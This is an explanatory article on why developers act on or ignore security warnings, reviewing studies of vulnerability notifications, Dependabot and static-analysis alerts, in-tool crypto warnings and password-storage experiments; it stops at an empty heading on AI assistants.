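# How developers receive safety warnings, and what makes them act

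## What is a safety warning to developers, and what must happen for it to work?

A safety warning is any message telling a developer that code, a component, a tool or an action could cause harm. It may come from the software's makers, a scanning program, a stranger on a forum or a security researcher. More recently, it may also come from a coding agent (an AI system that writes code, runs commands, reads files and uses tools for a developer), which stops and requests approval before it acts. Many warnings lead to no fix, even when they are correct.

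In early December 2025, the developers of React, a widely used library for building web interfaces, published a very clear warning about a flaw that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, and that the notice listed the four affected versions and the three new releases that fixed them. By December 12, attackers had broken into more than 50 organizations. More than 644,000 web domains were at risk, and over half still lacked the patch, according to ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025). Even so, patching nearly half of the domains within two weeks was a good result by the standards of this field.

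### Kinds of warning

React's notice was a security advisory, which describes a vulnerability, the versions it affects and the remedy. The maker addresses it to everyone who uses the product, so each reader has to work out whether it applies to them, which can be hard. React's developers, for example, had to explain that an application could be vulnerable even if it did not use the feature that contained the flaw.

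An automatic alert does part of that work. A scanner checks a project's components against known vulnerabilities, or searches the code for risky patterns, and flags a particular version or line. If the flagged code is harmless in context, the alert is a false positive.

A forum comment is not addressed to anyone in particular. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) traces a snippet of web server code posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2010. The code lets outsiders read files beyond the folder the server is meant to share. Commenters pointed this out in 2012, 2014 and 2018, and in the last two cases another developer insisted the code was safe. The researchers eventually found 1,756 open-source projects they could exploit through the same pattern.

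A private vulnerability report goes from the finder to a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the project. The finder usually follows coordinated disclosure, publishing only after a fix or a deadline. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes this from vulnerability notification, in which a finder scans for systems that still run flawed software and writes to whoever is responsible for them. The finder must first identify these people, and there may be thousands of them.

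A permission prompt appears before any harm is done. For example, when a coding agent is about to delete a file, work stops until the developer approves or refuses. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* places security messages on a scale from passive (an icon changes color) to active (the user cannot go on without responding). Permission prompts are at the active extreme, and advisories are close to the passive end.

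### CVE records and severity ratings

Advisories and alerts usually point to a CVE record, the public entry that gives a known vulnerability its standard identifier. React's flaw is CVE-2025-55182. The US standards agency NIST runs a database that supplements these records with a description, a list of affected software and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, more than the agency could keep up with, and in April 2026 it decided to add these details only to the most critical entries (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog*, 2026). NIST (2026) announced that it would move the backlog from before March 1 into a category called "Not Scheduled."

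The yearly number of CVE records has since grown, largely because people now use AI tools to search code for flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 records for 2026 by November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. According to VulnCheck's figures, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that has held steady.

A severity rating does little to identify that 1.4%, because it measures how much harm a flaw could do, not whether anyone will exploit it. High ratings are also common. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 flaws rated high or critical that notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to also consider evidence of exploitation, how exposed their own systems are, and how much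 an attack would harm the business. A developer who ignores another flaw rated 9.1 may be following a reasonable rule, even if ignoring that particular flaw is a mistake.

### From message to action

These messages can prevent harm only if the receiver processes them through several stages. The standard account comes from research on warnings about physical hazards. In *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) explain that receivers must turn their attention to the warning and keep it there long enough to take in the information. They must then understand it, believe it, feel motivated to comply, and do so. Processing can stop at any stage.

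Cranor adapted this model to computer security. She added capabilities, because some systems require things people cannot do, such as remembering random passwords. She also added interference, because an attacker or a technical fault may block or forge a message. Together, the two models give a chain of seven steps: delivery, attention, understanding, belief, motivation, ability and action.

Delivery can fail because nobody can identify the right recipient, the first problem listed in *Make notifications great again*, a study of large-scale vulnerability notification. Attention can fade through habituation. Cranor warns that frequent interruptions over minor hazards may lead people to ignore similar warnings about serious ones. Readers can also understand that something is dangerous without knowing what to do about it, so she wants every warning to include specific instructions.

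Experts follow complicated instructions more easily, Cranor writes, but they may also second-guess a warning and wrongly conclude that the risk is small. This seems to have happened in the argument under the 2010 snippet, where one developer tested the code and wrongly declared it safe. Akhoundali and colleagues think that such testers used a web browser or the command-line tool curl, which both tidy up an address before sending it and so remove the sequence of dots and slashes that makes the attack work.

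People who believe a warning may still not act on it. In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues observe that even experts dismiss warnings they understand, because they find them unimportant. Others think the problem is someone else's to fix. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed web hosting providers for *Behind the Curtain* and found that remediation was often limited because responsibilities were strictly divided, and providers saw flaws in web applications as the customer's responsibility.

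Ability covers skills and tools. It also matters whether developers believe that the remedy works and that they can carry it out. Psychologists call this belief efficacy, and it is a major topic in research on fear appeals, which are messages that persuade by stressing the harm. Acting on a warning can still fail, for example if a developer installs an update and can't tell whether it took effect.

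Let p₁ to p₇ be the share of recipients who pass each link in the chain, among those who passed the links before it. The share who act is p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇. If 80% pass every link, 0.8⁷, or 21%, act. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so if only 5% pass one link, at most 5% act, however good the rest of the message is. This formula is a way of counting people and doesn't model how they think. Cranor says that people may skip or repeat steps, and she offers her framework as something like a checklist.

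### A test on 44,790 websites

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues measured this chain in *Hey, You Have a Problem*. At the start of 2016 they had a list of 44,790 websites with confirmed vulnerabilities. Nearly all, 43,865, ran the publishing system WordPress with at least one of three known flaws that an update would fix. The other 925 were among the 10,000 most popular sites and had cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. As far as the researchers knew, the owners did not know about these flaws, and someone would have to write a fix for each one.

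The researchers split the sites at random into five equal groups. They emailed generic addresses such as webmaster@ and info@ for the first group, and the contact in the domain's registration record for the second. They emailed hosting providers for the third group and coordinators such as national computer emergency response teams (CERTs) for the fourth, asking these intermediaries to pass the warning on. They sent no warnings for the fifth group. The first emails went out on January 14, with reminders two and four weeks later. Until February 16, automatic probes checked whether each site was still exploitable.

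| Recipient of the warning | WordPress sites fixed (of 8,773) | Cross-site scripting sites fixed (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic addresses | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Registered domain contact | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| Hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| CERTs and other coordinators | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Stock and colleagues state in their summary that recipients successfully received 2,064 of the 35,832 reports sent (5.8%), and that about 40% of the reports that owners read led to a fix. Multiplying the two percentages gives 2.3%, or about 830 sites, but both percentages need careful interpretation.

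The 35,832 sites are those in the four notified groups, including nearly 2,000 for which the researchers found no address. "Received" means that someone opened the detailed technical report, through a link in the email or by replying to it, so the 5.8% combines delivery and reading. The researchers counted a site as "reached" if they got any sign of arrival, even an automatic reply. They reached 11,772 of the 17,916 sites assigned to intermediaries in this sense. However, one answer from a national CERT counted for every site on its list, and ten of the 18 national CERTs that responded never opened a report.

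The 5.8% could be too low, because the email itself named the flaw and an owner could have updated WordPress without opening the report. It could also be too high, because the person who opened a report was sometimes a CERT analyst who was checking it and couldn't fix the site. The 40% overstates the warning's effect because it includes owners who would have updated anyway. About 30% of WordPress sites were fixed within five days of someone opening the report, and after that the rate of fixes fell back to the control group's.

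Even so, the chain's rough product of 2.3% is close to the difference the experiment measured. Across both types of flaw, 25.5% of the notified sites were no longer exploitable at the end, compared with 22.9% of the control group, a difference of 2.7 percentage points.

The main problem was that few owners read the reports. If everyone who read a report had fixed the site, the result would have been 2.5 times better. If every owner had read the report and 40% had acted, it would have been 17 times better, although owners who open such emails are probably more diligent than those who don't, so the 40% might not hold. For half of the WordPress sites in the generic-address group, every email bounced. Mail systems rejected the warnings for 562 sites as spam. The five largest hosting providers were responsible for 2,082 sites and opened none of the reports. Afterwards the researchers tried putting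 the full details in the email so that owners didn't have to follow a link, but the WordPress owners who got this version fixed fewer sites. The longer message contained several links, which may have set off more spam filters.

These recipients were website owners, many of them probably small businesses or individuals, so the 5.8% does not apply to programmers at work. An alert inside a programming tool nearly always arrives, and a permission prompt always does, because work stops until someone answers it. Losses with these warnings therefore have to come later in the chain, in attention, belief and motivation.

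### Measuring success

The usual measure of a warning's success is the remediation rate, the share of warned people or projects that fix the problem within a stated time. The rate depends heavily on who counts as warned. Akhoundali and colleagues sent full details of the file-reading flaw to 464 projects, and 63 of them (14%) fixed it. Those 63 are under 4% of the 1,756 projects they had found to be exploitable. A rate of 100% is not always the right target, as some maintainers replied that the code ran only in development or testing.

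A remediation rate also means little without a control group, because some people fix problems unprompted. Without their control group, Stock and colleagues might have credited their emails with all 9,148 repaired sites, rather than about 960. In the WordPress control group, 1,134 sites had moved to a safe version through routine updates, and another 360 had gone offline or dropped WordPress. The cross-site scripting flaws had no ready-made update, and only four of 185 disappeared unprompted. Warnings raised the fix rate for these flaws almost sixfold, but seven in eight of the notified sites remained exploitable.

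Warnings can also lead to repairs in the control group, which makes them look less effective than they are. One administrator whom the researchers had told about a single site repaired several, and some owners had sites in both the notified and the control groups. Chance can also make warnings look more effective than they are. Nine of the 93 repaired cross-site scripting sites shared a flaw that disappeared from all of them on the same day, and none of the nine was in the control group.

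Surveys are cheaper than experiments, but they make warnings look more effective than they are. Akhoundali and colleagues asked the maintainers they had contacted what they thought of the reports. Fifteen answered, presumably the more interested ones, and most strongly agreed that such reports help improve security. Yet of the 464 projects that had received the details, 401 had not fixed the flaw.

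## Why do developers ignore automatic alerts, and which ones do they fix?

Developers get two kinds of automatic alerts. Some warn of known vulnerabilities in dependencies, the packages of other people's code that a project uses. Others come from static analysis, in which a program inspects the project's own code without running it. Developers ignore many of these alerts, sometimes for good reasons.

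### Outdated dependencies

Before automatic alerts were common, developers had to learn about vulnerable dependencies from advisories, and often didn't. In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, Kula, German and colleagues (2017) followed 4,659 GitHub projects and about 2,700 library versions. On average, the number of projects using a version at the end of the study was 81.5% of its peak. This figure is an average over library versions, although the abstract presents it as the share of projects with outdated dependencies.

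Advisories often made little difference. After an advisory about a file-upload library, its two vulnerable versions kept 98% and 86% of their peak users. In another case, the number of projects using a vulnerable web client rose from 165 to 209 after the advisory. The client's successor had a very different design, so switching would have taken a lot of work.

The researchers found 120 projects that had not reacted to five such advisories. They could contact 64, and 16 replied. Eleven of the 16 had not known about the vulnerability, which is the source of the paper's figure of 69% unaware developers. Eleven, mostly the same ones, updated after the email. The sample is small and self-selected, but the replies suggest that a direct message can work where a public notice has failed. One developer wrote that the project would have updated sooner if a warning had appeared during the build.

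### Alerts that come with an update

Bots now send such warnings and prepare the update too. The best known, GitHub's Dependabot, opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that maintainers can merge (accept) or close.

Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) studied Greenkeeper, an early bot of this type. They found that developers updated dependencies 1.6 times as often with the bot but merged only 32% of its pull requests, according to *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022). Developers feared that updates would break their code and got tired of the notifications. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a later study in which a large share of Greenkeeper's notifications took up maintainers' attention for no benefit.

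Maintainers merge pull requests that fix a known vulnerability more often than Greenkeeper's pull requests, which proposed updates of all kinds. Alfadel and colleagues (2021) found that maintainers merged 65% of Dependabot's security updates, most of them within a day. A later study by He and colleagues examined 37,313 security updates in 1,823 projects. Maintainers had merged about 75% of them, compared with 70% of Dependabot's ordinary updates, a difference of only about five percentage points. However, by default only a project's administrators could see the banner that marked a pull request as a security update.

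The 75% overstates the bot's success, because He and colleagues chose projects that had merged at least ten of its pull requests. But a flaw may still have been fixed even if the pull request wasn't merged. The researchers looked at ten unmerged pull requests that had closed after some human activity. Dependabot had closed nine of them itself, because a newer version had come out or someone had updated by hand.

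Developers seem to ignore automatic alerts mainly because they fear that the update will break something. In a survey of 131 developers, 85% agreed that they merge the pull request quickly if their project's automated tests pass, and otherwise update manually. Dependabot can show a compatibility score, the percentage of test runs in other projects that passed after the same update. Maintainers merged only 30% of pull requests with a score below 80%, but 84% of those with a score between 95% and 99%. The score could reassure many developers if more pull requests had one, but only 3.4% did.

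### The rates in 2026

Hasan, Pan and colleagues followed 832 vulnerabilities in packages from Maven, a package system for Java, to the projects that depended on those packages (*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, 2026). They could date 1,677 cases in which a project moved to a fixed release. In 85% of these, the project moved only after the vulnerability had appeared in NIST's public database, and the median delay after that was 88 days. The sample excludes projects that never updated, so projects overall probably respond more slowly than this.

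Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the update. In the two most common patterns, the pull request or issue appeared a median of 105 and 58 days after the vulnerability became public. The project then changed its code on the same day or within about a week. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 of these pull requests and issues, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Most of these projects seem to have become safe through routine maintenance, with little influence from the warning, although developers may have known about a flaw without writing it down.

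The comparison of Dependabot's settings supports the same conclusion. Dependabot proposes security updates to fix known vulnerabilities and version updates for every new release, whether or not the release fixes a flaw.

| Dependabot use when the project updated | Cases | Median days from fixed release to update | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of Dependabot | 993 | 110.6 | 52.9% |
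| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 | 31.0% |

The fastest route to a fix therefore involves no warning. This is partly because the fixed release came out before the public entry for about 82% of the vulnerabilities, so a bot that proposes every release can offer the fix early. A security update has to wait for GitHub to review the advisory. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, put the average wait at 35 days for advisories published between July 2022 and August 2025, and at about 19 days for a later group, mostly from 2026. Projects that switch on version updates are probably also better maintained, so the bot doesn't explain the whole difference.

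Version updates also add to developers' workload. He and colleagues found that Dependabot opened more than 13 version-update pull requests for every security one. About 43% of the projects they studied had changed the settings that control which updates the bot proposes and how often, and 11% had abandoned it for alternatives.

Meanwhile, GitHub is publishing many more of the reviewed advisories that set off Dependabot's alerts. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 in 2026 up to September 23, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about four times the earlier yearly number. Maintainers of popular packages also have to deal with vulnerability reports that people write with AI. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time maintainers took to get from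 report to fix hardly changed. For the developers who use these packages, nobody seems to have published a merge rate for security updates that covers the 2026 surge, so the 65% and 75% figures may be out of date.

### Alerts that are true but irrelevant

An alert can correctly identify a vulnerability in a package even when it poses no real risk to the project that uses the package. Dan Abramov, then a developer of React, made this complaint about npm audit, a command that lists known vulnerabilities in a JavaScript project's dependencies, in a 2021 blog post called *npm audit: Broken by Design*. One of his examples was a flaw that lets an attacker slow a program down by giving it specially written text. The affected package was a build tool that read only the project's own configuration, on the developer's own computer, so developers could only have exploited the flaw against themselves.

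Some developers who replied to Kula and colleagues objected that the vulnerability did not affect their project. One wrote that "it's a test dependency, so the vulnerability doesn't really apply." Another pointed out that the vulnerable component handled only automatic updates and used no encryption, so a flaw in checking encrypted connections did not matter there. A developer in the survey by He and colleagues wanted Dependabot to ignore vulnerabilities in packages that never reach the finished product.

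These developers may sometimes be wrong, as the argument over the 2010 web server snippet showed. Matching version numbers can't show whether they are, because that depends on who controls the data that reaches the vulnerable code. Someone has to check, which takes time.

### Static-analysis warnings

Johnson and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers with an average of ten years' experience to find out why people didn't use static-analysis tools. The interviewees complained about false positives, tools that did not fit into their work, and poor explanations of the defects, according to Wadhams (2024) in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*. Wadhams also reviewed 89 recent papers. Most mentioned false positives, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. This is a count of what researchers write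 about, and researchers read each other's papers, so it doesn't measure how often developers run into each problem.

Independent testing partly supports the complaint about explanations. Wadhams reports that Nachtigall and colleagues installed and tested 46 tools. More than half gave too little detail in their warnings, and over three quarters made poor suggestions for fixing the problem. Many didn't let developers mark a false positive to keep it out of the next scan.

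It is hard to find out how many warnings developers ignore. Wienczkowski (2026), in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, reports that 56% of the security warnings in 30 Java projects were never addressed, but it would be unwise to rely on this number. Wienczkowski credits it to a 2019 paper, *An Empirical Study of Security Warnings from Static Application Security Testing Tools* (Aloraini, Nagappan and colleagues), and lists the wrong co-authors. The abstract of that paper doesn't contain the figure and describes a different study, which ran six tools on 116 C++ projects to find out which types of warning are most often false.

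*Understanding Static Code Warnings* (2019) cites earlier research in which 35% to 91% of warnings were unactionable, meaning that developers would not act on them because they were not real bugs. An average would mean little, because the range runs from quite useful tools to tools that waste developers' time on nine warnings out of ten.

A warning may disappear from a project's history because someone fixed the bug, or because someone deleted or rewrote the code for another reason. *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022) examined 1,357 warnings that had disappeared and judged only 660 (49%) to be actionable. Counting every such warning as a fix may therefore give about twice the true number.

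### Google's limit and Facebook's timing

At Google, analyzers run on every proposed code change, and their warnings appear in code review, before the change is merged. Wienczkowski writes that Google's developers routinely dismissed or disabled analyzers with a false positive rate above roughly 10%, so the company made this the limit. Google measures the rate by comparing the warnings developers fix with those they dismiss, so a correct warning that nobody finds useful still counts against the analyzer.

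Facebook's experience shows that accuracy alone isn't enough to get developers to fix alerts. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich, Logozzo and O'Hearn, 2019) describes how the company first ran its analyzer, Infer, overnight on a whole codebase and assigned the findings to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. When the company ran the same analysis on each proposed change and showed the findings during code review, the fix rate rose to about 70%.

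The difference probably arises because, during review, developers still have the code in their heads, have to edit it anyway, and know whose job the fix is. To fix a finding in old code, someone has to stop other work, remember or learn how the code works, and risk breaking something that people rely on.

This was a change of practice, not a randomized experiment, and the overnight trial involved only a few dozen findings. The warnings also differed. Bugs in the old code had remained while people used it, which is some evidence that they were not urgent, while nobody had used the new code yet. Even so, the jump from near 0% to 70% is much larger than any effect in the experiment with emails to website owners.

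The same idea can reduce a backlog. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (2022) argues for showing developers the warnings a change has just introduced rather than the thousands of old ones they have shown little interest in, but it doesn't measure the effect. Wadhams tried something similar by sending findings to a team's existing issue tracker. The developers said this made them more willing to use the tool, but their opinion doesn't show that they fixed more warnings.

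Attaching a fix to a warning also helps. Marcilio (2019) wrote a program that automatically repaired violations of 11 static-analysis rules and sent 920 repairs to open-source Java projects in 38 pull requests. Maintainers accepted 84% of the repairs, nearly all without changes. Marcilio had chosen rules that developers often fixed anyway, so the result probably wouldn't hold for an average warning.

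### When ignoring alerts is reasonable

In the classic paper *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that users who reject security advice are often being rational. Following the advice takes everyone a little effort every day, but only a few people would suffer the harm it prevents, so the total effort can easily outweigh the harm. People who write the advice tend to ignore the value of users' time.

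In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues point out that every recommendation takes up the time of the engineer who investigates it. They warn that judging a rule by how many recommendations it produces favors noisy rules.

Suppose a developer gets 100 alerts, five of which matter, and each alert takes 15 minutes to check. Checking them all takes 25 hours, or five hours for each alert that matters. If fixing a real problem takes another hour, the developer spends six hours for each problem fixed.

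More generally, let p be the share of alerts that matter. Let c be the hours needed to check an alert, f the hours needed to fix a real problem, and L the expected hours lost by leaving it in place. Checking an alert takes c hours and has a probability p of saving L − f hours, so it is worthwhile if p(L − f) > c, or L > f + c/p. In the example, L has to exceed 1 + 0.25/0.05 = 6 hours. Because L is an expected loss, it includes the chance that nobody ever attacks. If the chance of an attack through a given flaw is 1%, the attack would have to cause the developer more than 600 hours of work to make checking worthwhile.

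The term c/p shows why false positives matter so much:

| Share of alerts that matter | Checking time per alert that matters, at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|
| 5% (the example) | 5 hours |
| 9% (worst case in the 2019 range) | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 65% (best case in the 2019 range) | 23 minutes |
| 90% (Google's limit) | 17 minutes |

A developer who has learned from experience that a stream of alerts is like the one in the first row can reasonably stop reading it. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent's permission prompts.

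But missing one of the few alerts that matter can be extremely costly. A developer who had stopped reading dependency alerts by December 2025 might have missed the one about React. The average loss is a poor guide when a single loss can ruin a company. The calculation also counts only the developer's own losses. When attackers steal data through a flaw, much of the harm falls on customers, who had no say in whether anyone read the alert. Ignoring alerts can therefore harm other people even when it is reasonable for the developer.

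Developers can also check only some of the alerts. *Understanding Static Code Warnings* describes a program that learns from each warning a developer checks to choose which ones to show next. It found about 90% of the actionable warnings after developers had inspected only 20% to 30% of all warnings. If that held for the 100 alerts above, a developer who read 25 of them would find four or all five of the ones that matter. This would take about an hour and 25 minutes for each important alert found, instead of five hours. However, these were ordinary code warnings, and for security the missing 10% might include the most serious one.

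### Paying developers for security

Another possibility is to give developers a larger stake in the result. One developer wrote to Kula and colleagues that security came after the features customers had ordered, and that it was sometimes hard to explain to customers why security mattered. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward would change such priorities. They divided 84 students in a software engineering course into 14 teams. Some teams could earn bonus points for improving their results on three security scanners, while the others were graded the same way but without the bonus.

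The researchers divided the number of scanner findings by the number of lines of code, so that teams with larger programs were not at a disadvantage. After each stage of the project, they compared this density with that of the previous stage. The whole team earned points if the density had fallen, and there was no penalty if it had risen.

The teams with the security bonus had significantly fewer findings per line (β = −0.396, p = 0.034). If the statistical model has its usual form, this is a reduction of about a third. The effect was clearer in server code than in user-interface code. Both groups wrote similar amounts of code, so longer programs don't explain the lower rate.

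The paper's subtitle mentions "micropayments", but the students received grade points, not money. The experiment also had only fourteen teams, and a professional with a deadline may react differently from a student who wants a better grade. The more serious problem is that the same scanner findings determined both the reward and the measure of success. A team could earn the same points for removing a false positive as for fixing a real vulnerability, and the scanners also counted some problems unrelated to security. The experiment shows that developers will deal with more warnings if they are rewarded for it, but it doesn't show how much safer their programs became.

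## Do warnings inside programming tools lead developers to write safer code?

Dependabot and most static-analysis tools report problems in existing code. A tool can also warn developers while they are still working on the code, when changing it takes the least effort. In experiments, such warnings have led to much safer code, but the experiments are small, and the best-known ones tested warnings together with ready-made fixes.

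### A library that warns its users

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, added warnings to PyCrypto, a Python library for encrypting data. PyCrypto offers some outdated encryption methods that attackers can break. A program that uses one of them runs normally, so the developer has no sign that anything is wrong. When such a program ran, the modified library printed a warning in the console, the text window that shows a program's output. The warning identified the weak method, the line of code that used it and the possible harm, followed by secure code to replace it. It also contained links to further information and instructions for turning the warning off.

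The researchers sent 38,533 invitations to developers on GitHub, without mentioning security, and also advertised in forums. The 53 people whose results they used had nearly 16 years of experience on average. Each did two short tasks for an imaginary app that volunteers would use to collect sensitive information in dangerous places. The tasks were to create and store an encryption key and to encrypt a text. The researchers randomly assigned people to the ordinary or the modified library.

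With the modified library, 50.7% of solutions were secure, compared with 26.9% with the ordinary one. The paper's main figure, that 73% of the participants who received the advice fixed their code, is based on eight of 11 cases. In the control group, 22 solutions would have triggered the same warning, and the developers made only one of them secure.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but its size is very uncertain. With 11 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Five more people quit the study after seeing a warning. If none of them would have fixed their code, the rate falls to about half, still far above one in 22.

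Everyone who was shown the warning noticed it, but one person tried to suppress it and two ignored it. The bigger problem was that, in the group with the modified library, the warning appeared for only half of the 22 insecure solutions, because the others contained mistakes it didn't cover, such as a starting value that wasn't random.

The warnings had no significant effect on how usable participants found the library. This is weak evidence that warnings don't annoy people, since only one of the ten usability questions was about error messages, and nobody had time to get tired of the warning. The warning was also nearly always right, because the name of the weak method appears in the code. Scanners that have to infer how data moves through a program produce many more false positives.

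### What developers wanted from the warning

The layout of this warning came from guidelines for warning ordinary computer users. Two years later, for *Listen to Developers!*, Gorski, Acar and colleagues asked 25 professional developers in four focus groups to design a better one. The developers wanted five elements: a label such as "WARNING", a short title stating the problem, the location in the code, a link to details, and color.

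Some of the advice for end-user warnings did not work for developers. The guidelines recommend a comprehensive description of the risk, but most of the developers found the 2018 warning much too long for a console. "First I thought if I could print it out as a PDF," one of them joked. Consoles already contain many other messages, and one participant's project produced a couple of thousand warnings. Red was also a problem, because developers associate it with errors that stop a program from working. They expected a warning to be yellow or orange.

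The guidelines also recommend avoiding technical jargon. The 2018 warning had already departed from this advice by using programming terms, which developers know, but it left out most cryptography terms, which many developers don't know.

The developers wanted to be able to turn the warning off, for example when an old system required a weak method. But several thought the instructions for that belonged in the documentation, because people would copy them carelessly. They were happy with the long version of the warning in programming environments that can hide the details until someone asks for them.

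Many participants did not want warnings to include a ready-made fix. Only six of the 23 who sketched a warning included a secure alternative. Most groups thought code examples didn't belong in a console message, saying that the right replacement depends on the context and that examples go out of date. One man suggested including code, then changed his mind because he expected he would paste it in without thinking.

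People's behavior in 2018 partly supports them. Of the eight who fixed their code, three used the suggested code unchanged. The other five chose a different secure encryption mode, although two of them seem to have had trouble getting the suggestion to run. The recommendation may therefore have mattered more than the code. However, the focus groups show only what 25 men from the Cologne area preferred. The researchers didn't test the shorter warning, so it could be more popular and still lead to fewer fixes.

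### Pointing to a safer example

Many developers copy code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where some examples are insecure and readers often overlook the comments pointing this out. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to recognize insecure encryption code on the site. For 99.4% of the insecure examples, they found a secure one that served the same purpose.

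They then built a modified version of the site, with a warning on each insecure example and a list of secure alternatives below it. If someone copied insecure code anyway, the rest of the page blurred as a reminder. In a laboratory study, 16 students used this version and 11 used the site without these changes. The students had an hour for five programming tasks, and nobody told them to think about security.

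The students with the modified site wrote significantly more secure code overall, but the effect varied a lot between tasks. When they had to create an encryption key, 84.6% of their solutions were secure, compared with 40% in the control group. When they had to check a server's certificate, the figures were 76.9% and 33.3%. Both groups did well at choosing an encryption method (86.7% and 81.8%), so there was little left to improve.

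On the other two tasks, the modified site didn't help significantly. One was to choose a secure version of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Only 38.5% succeeded, and every insecure solution came from an example with a clear warning. The other was to create a random starting value for encryption, and 46.2% succeeded. Four of the insecure solutions reused code that the system had wrongly recommended as safe. In the rest, students had combined parts of secure examples in insecure ways. Recommending a fix can therefore do harm if the recommendation is wrong, or if people use only part of it.

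The warnings alone did little. Records of what the students copied show that each group copied insecure code about 27 times for every 100 times it copied secure code. After copying insecure code, students in the control group tended to paste it into their solutions, while those with the modified site tended to discard it and look for something else. Fischer and colleagues think the reminder at the moment of copying was the most likely reason, but they didn't test it separately, and the list of alternatives may have been just as important.

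### Being told to store passwords securely

Alena Naiakshina and colleagues used a much simpler message in a series of studies. They asked people to write a website's registration page and told some of them to store users' passwords securely. A secure program stores a hash, a scrambled version of the password that is very hard to reverse, instead of the password itself. It also adds random data, called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

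In the first study, with 20 computer science students, everyone who had not received the instruction stored the passwords as readable text. In a later study, significantly fewer freelance developers protected the passwords when they had not received the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 7, the freelancers' first submissions averaged 0.4 without the instruction and 1.8 with it.

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated this work in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* to find out whether the instruction still matters now that developers have AI assistants. They hired 80 freelancers and randomly assigned them to four groups of 20. They then asked anyone whose code stored passwords unprotected to revise it to store them securely.

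| Instruction before the task | Mean score at first (of 7) | Unprotected passwords at first | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 of 20 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 17 of 20 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 3 of 20 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 of 20 | 3.9 |

The security instruction made a large and statistically significant difference, whether or not people also had to use AI. Telling people to use AI without giving them the security instruction did not help.

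The request to revise the code also worked well. Of the 41 people who received it, 33 then hashed the passwords, and 19 reached six points, which the researchers treat as the industry standard. Six made no changes, and their replies suggest that they thought the passwords were already safe. Most of the six had used Base64, a way of rewriting data that anyone can undo, and some called it encryption. They apparently cared about security but misunderstood the problem, so a message explaining that Base64 offers no protection might have persuaded them.

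These instructions came from the client paying for the work and made security part of the job, so they had an authority that a warning from a library or a website lacks. The results still suggest that many developers who write insecure code are able to do better but don't think anyone has asked them to. In a smaller study by Yardim and colleagues with 21 students, two participants who had left the passwords unprotected or only partly protected said they would have stored them securely if they had been working for a company.

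### Is it the warning, the fix or the timing?

Most of these experiments changed several things at once, so they can't show which one mattered.

| Experiment | What the treated group received | What the design can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Gorski and colleagues | A warning with secure code, when the program ran | Nothing, because the control group received neither |
| Fischer and colleagues | Warnings, secure alternatives and a reminder when copying | Very little, although the copying records give some clues |
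| Yardim and colleagues | An instruction without code, before the task | The effect of a message without a fix |

In the password studies, a message could work without a fix attached, partly because a fix was easy to find. All seven students who protected the passwords in the study by Yardim and colleagues had copied code from an AI assistant or a website, but the quality of that code varied. ChatGPT recommended a strong hashing method to two of them, but the method needed an extra library that they did not want to install or could not get to work. They asked for something simpler and accepted a weaker method. An attached fix would probably have helped these two if it had worked immediately.

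The evidence on timing is less clear. The freelancers who were asked for security only after submitting code that left passwords unprotected did at least as well as those who knew from the start. But they had a second attempt and a program that already worked, and the request concerned a mistake they had just made. The best evidence that timing matters is still the jump in Facebook's fix rate when the company began showing its analyzer's findings during code review instead of after overnight runs.

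An experiment that separated the effect of the warning from that of the secure code would have to be much larger. Suppose a warning alone led 55% of developers to fix their code, and a warning with secure code led 73% to do so. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 108 warned developers in each group. Gorski and colleagues got 11 cases from more than 38,000 invitations.

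### Programming with AI assistants

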